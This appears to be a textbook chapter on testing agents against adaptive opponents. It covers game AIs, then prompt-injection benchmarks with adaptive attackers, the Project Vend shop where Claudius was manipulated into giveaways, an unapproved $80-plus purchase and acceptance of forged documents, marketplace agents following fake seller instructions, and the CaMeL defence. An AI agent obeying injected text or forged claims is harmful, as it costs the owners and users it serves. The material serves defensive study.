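Ladder opponents differ from an agent's training partners, and doing well against one group doesn't guarantee doing well against the other. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, studied this in a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Two of the training recipes, A and A-plus, differed in a single setting. Under A, agents came to play mostly against past copies of themselves, while A-plus reserved at least 40% of opponent choices for a fixed group of other players.

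Two language models won 7.3% of their games against the A-plus agents and 14.8% against the agents from recipe A. A-plus also did best of the five recipes against a random player and a simple rule-based bot. Yet in a playoff among the 20 strongest trained agents, the three from A-plus finished 16th, 17th and 20th. The recipe that did best in the playoff had an average place of 5.4, but the language models won 11.6% of their games against its agents.

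Ananda Kumar suggests that playing past copies prepares an agent for strong opponents that play as it does, while playing outsiders prepares it for unfamiliar styles. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because each training recipe was run with only one random seed. The random player and the rule-based bot were also among the training opponents, so only the language models were new. Those models were weak, and one did no better than the random player in their games against each other. None of the four opponents learned from its losses, so the experiment didn't test how the agents perform against opponents that adapt.

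In the same tournament, a single rating can hide how an agent did against particular opponents. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of trios formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided every matchup. Some of these cycles may be due to chance in close matchups. The highest-rated agent ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest, so high win rates against weak players made up for losing most of its games against some others.

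Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared league training with four other methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. The league's main exploiter beat every earlier version of the main agent with high probability, so it was finding weaknesses that the main agent could learn to fix. On the left side of the screen, the best league agent had a rating of 1682, compared with 1262 for the best agent from any other method. On the right side, it had a rating of 1503, slightly below both the best rival method and the game's scripted opponent, which was rated 1541.

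The scripted opponent could beat most of the trained agents, so a method can rank well among learning systems and still produce agents that are vulnerable to simple, fixed tactics. The league's lead may also be partly due to more training, since it trained for about 640 million steps and the simplest method for 46 million.

Ding also describes a more direct test, which is to train an opponent against each frozen agent. The result depends on how good the training method is, so Ding's software also lets people play against the agents.

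### What a high rank measures

The three public tests gave opponents very different chances to adapt.

| | AlphaStar, final version | OpenAI Five | Generals.io agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 90 | 7,257 | 1,147 |
| Did opponents know what they faced? | Only that it was possible | Yes | The two strongest did |
| Most games reported for one opponent | Not reported | At least 10 | 249 in two months |
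| Result | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Won 99.4% of games | Won 82.5% of games and ranked first |

A high ladder rank is good evidence that an agent can play well against people it has never faced. These opponents use many styles and don't share the blind spots of the agent's training partners. An agent that had learned only to beat copies of itself would probably not stay at the top for ten weeks.

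A rank is much less informative about an agent's worst-case performance. If one opponent in 1,000 learned to beat the agent every time, its rating would hardly change. People used KataGo for years before anyone reported its ring weakness.

The number of rematches matters because people need time to find a weakness. If an opponent tries a new idea in every game and one idea in 100 works, the chance of having found one that works is 3% after three games and 92% after 249. The opponent may then need several more games to be sure that the first win wasn't luck. Anonymous accounts also slow this down, because players can't pool what they have learned about an opponent they don't recognise.

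To test on a ladder whether opponents can adapt to an agent, developers can disclose which account is the agent's, leave the agent unchanged and let the same people play it for months. Publishing each opponent's results in order would then make a rising win rate easy to see. The Generals.io deployment came close to this. But a person who plays ten games a day finishes only 3,650 in a year, while the adversary that beat KataGo trained on about a million.

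## Language-model agents that face adaptive attackers and customers

A person may need months to find a weakness in a game-playing agent, but a language model can search for weaknesses in an agent built on another language model in minutes, because that agent works with ordinary text. Companies now let such agents read email, review documents, buy things and bargain with customers. Some of the text comes from people who gain when the agents make mistakes. In a prompt injection, for example, someone plants text in an email, file or web page, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction.

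Developers cannot compute a safe strategy for the agent because they cannot write down a payoff table for every message an attacker might send. They instead measure how often attacks succeed, and that rate depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that react

Most safety benchmarks use attacks collected in advance, so the attacker can't adapt to the defender. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a language model writes new attacks during the test. Each of its 21 scenarios gives a defending model a job, such as reviewing expense claims, and lets the attacker write part of what the defender reads. A program then checks the defender's output for a specific failure, such as approving a particular claim.

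Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each pairing played five battles in every scenario, for a total of 945. A battle ended at the attacker's first success or after 15 rounds. After each round, the attacker saw the defender's reply and the result of the check. The table gives the share of battles the attacker had won by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
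|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. They re-scored the saved transcripts for the full paper, which probably explains the difference.

A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost perfectly safe. But 15 rounds give the attacker more tries as well as more information. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran three scenarios in which every attacker had 15 tries but only some could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. In these scenarios, the ability to react mattered much more than the number of tries. The success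 rate was still rising at round 15, so the figures are lower bounds, as is the measured exploitability of a game program.

The defenders had no memory of earlier rounds, as when an attacker opens a new session for every attempt or an agent handles each email separately. In a further test, letting the defender remember the conversation cut the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 to 17. Correcting the attackers' instructions, which had wrongly described each round as a new session, reduced the wins further, to 8. Nearly all of the drop from 31 to 17 came from one scenario, in which the defender listed action items from a meeting. Memory made little difference in a scenario where the defender had to protect a password.

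### Different weaknesses and different attackers

The overall rates for Opus and GPT-5.4 are too close to show which is safer, but the two models fail in different scenarios. In the password scenario, attackers beat Opus in 9 of 15 battles, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini in 1 of 15 each. When the defender had to decide whether to accept a conference paper, attackers beat Gemini in 8 of 15 battles and never beat Opus or GPT-5.4. Both differences appeared again in a repeat with 60 battles per defender.

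Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the 21 scenarios rank the defenders. The paper gives a value of only 0.13, though its abstract gives 0.21. A company that chose a model by its overall rate could therefore pick the worst one for its intended use.

The measured success rate also depends on which model attacks. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini 38 and GPT-5.4 17. A developer who tested with GPT-5.4 alone would have measured about a third of Opus's success rate. Attacking models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so a low rate may reflect refusals rather than a strong defender.

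Jain and colleagues report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker. That comparison overstates the benefit of pooling, because the three attackers also fought three times as many battles and every success counted as distinct, since no two used exactly the same text. The number of scenarios in which each defender failed is a more informative measure. Adding the other two attackers to Opus exposed no new failed scenarios for Opus as a defender, one for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini.

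When Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful battles, the messages worked again on the same defender in 67% of trials, but on a different defender in only 12%. A fixed collection of attacks found against one model can therefore make another model look much safer than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that published defences tested on fixed attacks did much worse against adaptive ones.

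These scenarios are limited evidence about deployed agents, because the defenders only produced text and could not carry out actions, and most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender had just five battles. The experiments show that a static test can badly underestimate risk, but they do not show how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

### A shop whose customers learned to get discounts

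Customers can also be adaptive opponents, even if they are only having fun. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Its customers, who were Anthropic employees, immediately tried to make it misbehave.

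Claudius refused to supply sensitive items but was easy to bargain with. Employees talked it into handing out discount codes, and other customers used those discounts to lower prices Claudius had already quoted them. It gave some items away and sold tungsten cubes at a loss. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its employee discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days. The shop lost money. These customers mostly just had to ask for better terms, whereas a seller who exploits a learning buyer has to plan prices around the buyer's algorithm.

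Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with several changes:

- Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop.
- Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering an item.
- Its instructions required it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions.

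After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic concluded that they shared many blind spots. The required research seems to have helped more. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, but it is hard to tell how much each change contributed because the changes overlapped and customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

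Employees then found other weaknesses. One persuaded Claudius that a colleague had won an election for chief executive. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts.

The Wall Street Journal's newsroom gave the shop a harder test in November 2025. Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, describes three weeks with both versions. The first version kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, one persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages to give everything away for a day, and another got it to set every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and gave it away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt, though the newspaper later returned the console.

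After a week, Anthropic switched to the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. This version refused discounts for a while. Then the reporter who had spent 140 messages on the first version produced forged company documents, both agents accepted them, and everything was free again. The changes that had made the shop profitable among Anthropic's employees did not protect it from someone who had practised on the earlier version. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long record of conversations may have made Claudius lose track of its goals. They also said that this model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

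Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that the project has since grown into AI-run stores and cafés. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a store that had no customers and was losing money in September, which is an ordinary business failure rather than exploitation.

Newer models do better in simulation. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which has models run a simulated vending business for a year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500, compared with $11,200 for Claude Opus 5. These results show progress in running a business, but the simulation doesn't include a newsroom of people trying to trick the model. Repeating the Journal's test with a current model would better measure resistance to manipulation.

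### A controlled market without adaptation

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared agents in simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. Each buying agent searched for businesses, asked them questions and paid for one of the offers it received. If the order met all of the customer's requirements, the customer gained its value minus its price. Otherwise the customer lost the price. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the wanted items.

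Some businesses made misleading claims in their descriptions or included fake instructions to the buying agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used fake instructions. But the researchers had written the manipulative text in advance, and the businesses didn't revise it when it failed. Sonnet 4.5's result is therefore closer to withstanding the first round of Jain and colleagues' benchmark than to withstanding all 15. The same model ran the second version of the newsroom shop, where one persistent reporter defeated it.

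The buying agents also had a weakness that a business could exploit without deceiving anyone. In tests of how the order of offers affected their choice, they accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. A business's best response to such buyers is to answer quickly and charge more. Suppose a customer values an item at $20, and a fast business offers it for $14 while a slower one would charge $8. An agent that takes the first offer leaves the customer with a gain of $6 instead of $12.

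When the number of an agent's search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their market learned from earlier results. Real sellers would soon notice that speed mattered more than price, so the losses could grow over time. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) describes a pricing benchmark that comes closer to these conditions, with opponents that adapt and buyers whose preferences change partway through.

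A better agent can also gain an advantage through ordinary bargaining. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in four parallel markets. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. People represented by Haiku rated their deals just as fair as people represented by Opus did. The market wasn't set up to be adversarial, but an owner whose agent loses a little on every deal may never notice.

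### Training against an attacker that learns

One response is to train the agent against an attacker that learns at the same time. In Go, nine rounds of attack and defence made KataGo harder to beat but left it vulnerable to new versions of the same attack. Language gives an attacker far more options than Go does, so there is little reason to expect training alone to cover every message.

In bargaining experiments, training against rivals helped an agent but did not prevent every failure. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes an agent that learned from isolated negotiations and then made far fewer deals once rival agents competed for the same scarce customers. An agent of the same design that trained against rivals avoided this collapse, but then failed because some of its inputs had different values in use than in training.

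*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a buyer before and after training against a seller who begged for a quick deal. The buyer went over its budget 7.81% of the time before training and 0.20% afterwards. The trained buyer also kept a larger share of the gains from trade than GPT-5.4 did. But the seller played a fixed character, and one who studied the buyer might find arguments that work more often. Payment software that rejects any amount above the budget would reduce the rate to zero, whatever the seller wrote.

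Training can therefore lower the success rate of known kinds of attack, but it can't set a limit on what a new attacker will achieve. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) likewise points out that defences that rely on prompts or further training offer no formal guarantee. Measured resistance to attack has still improved. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result to that date on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

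Anthropic suspects that Claudius behaved like a friend who wants to be nice because Claude was trained to be helpful. An agent that has learned to distrust its customers may resist their tricks but also refuse reasonable refund requests, so how much usefulness it loses depends on how suspicious it becomes.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A system can also block a user after several suspicious messages. How much this helps depends on how quickly the attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

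If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would succeed about 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The actual figures are lower, which suggests that some targets are easy to break and others resist repeated attacks. A limit of ten attempts would still let through a third of the attacks, so only a very strict limit gives much protection.

The limit also applies to each account separately. If 1,000 strangers each try one attack with a 4.7% chance of success, about 47 will succeed. Someone who can open many accounts gets many attempts, and someone with access to another copy of the agent can practise there first. In Jain and colleagues' replays, recorded attacks worked again on the same model two thirds of the time, which suggests that this practice would often help.

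This protection comes from the system around the model, and it works only if that system can recognise a returning user. It also hinders honest users who need a second try. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran, agents handled 92.9% of ordinary requests properly on the first attempt and 97.4% within three. The comparison is rough because each retry used a new question, but it suggests that a strict limit on attempts would turn away a noticeable number of honest users.

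### Updating after an attack

Developers can also repair an agent after seeing how it fails. Jain and colleagues instructed the defender, in an added paragraph, to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Its wins dropped from 13 of 45 to none in the conference-paper scenario, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario, where the weakness was unrelated to the one the new paragraph addressed.

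The paragraph did not visibly reduce helpfulness in a small test with ordinary requests, where a language model judged 22 of 30 answers helpful without it and 23 of 30 with it. In real use, however, people often send genuine corrections after the original document, and an agent that follows the paragraph too strictly would ignore those as well.

Updates may not stop the next attack, and they come too late to help the first victims. Their value depends on how quickly the developer notices a problem. The newsroom's journalists discussed their successes openly on Slack, but a thief would have kept quiet, making the problem harder to notice.

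### Restricting what the agent can do

Changing only the software around a model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In Jain and colleagues' competition, every team used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote its own software for handling inputs and outputs. Attackers beat the organisers' basic defender in 29.6% of battles and one team's defender in 8.5%. That team's agents handled ordinary requests about as well as the basic version, although the battles and the test of ordinary requests may have used different versions of the team's software.

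The environment in which a model operates matters just as much for stronger models. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

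These are still measurements, and a cleverer attacker might do better. CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it divides the work:

1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the plan and is the only part that can use tools such as email or payments.
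3. A second language model reads outside material and extracts information from it, but cannot use tools or change the plan.
4. The interpreter labels every piece of information with its source and who may see it. Before each use of a tool, it checks these labels against fixed rules and allows or blocks the action.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find an invoice in their inbox and pay it. The plan exists before either model reads any email, so a malicious message can't add a step that forwards the inbox to a stranger. The message might still make the second model report the wrong account number. Because that number is labeled as coming from an email, a rule can block the payment unless the account is on a list of known suppliers.

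This is the closest that language-model agents come to von Neumann's guarantee. It covers every message an attacker could write and any number of attempts, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. It comes from the interpreter and its rules, so it doesn't depend on the second model recognising a trick. Like the minimax theorem, it has assumptions. The interpreter must work correctly, the rules must cover the harmful actions, and the first model must turn an honest request into a sensible plan.

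On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections, and agents completed about as many tasks as without it, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. The loss will be larger when an agent must decide what to do from what it reads. An assistant that must follow the instructions in a colleague's email can't write its whole plan before opening the email. Strict rules also block some legitimate actions, such as paying a new supplier, until a person approves them.

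CaMeL's design also does not ensure good judgement. In the conference-paper scenario, the attacker's text is part of what the agent has to assess. CaMeL could stop the agent from emailing the paper to a stranger, but the agent might still accept a bad paper. Claudius had a similar problem, because its job was to respond to the people who were trying to fool it.

A shop can still limit the damage with simpler rules, such as having its checkout software reject any price below cost, whatever the agent had promised. That rule would have stopped the tungsten sales and the newsroom giveaways, but a person would then have to approve selling old stock below cost.

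An agent's spending needs its own limit. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* reports that the newsroom agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval. The PlayStation 5 it bought costs several times that, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit failed. If software had enforced the limit without exceptions, it would have blocked the purchase, but it would also have kept the shop from stocking profitable items that cost more than $80.
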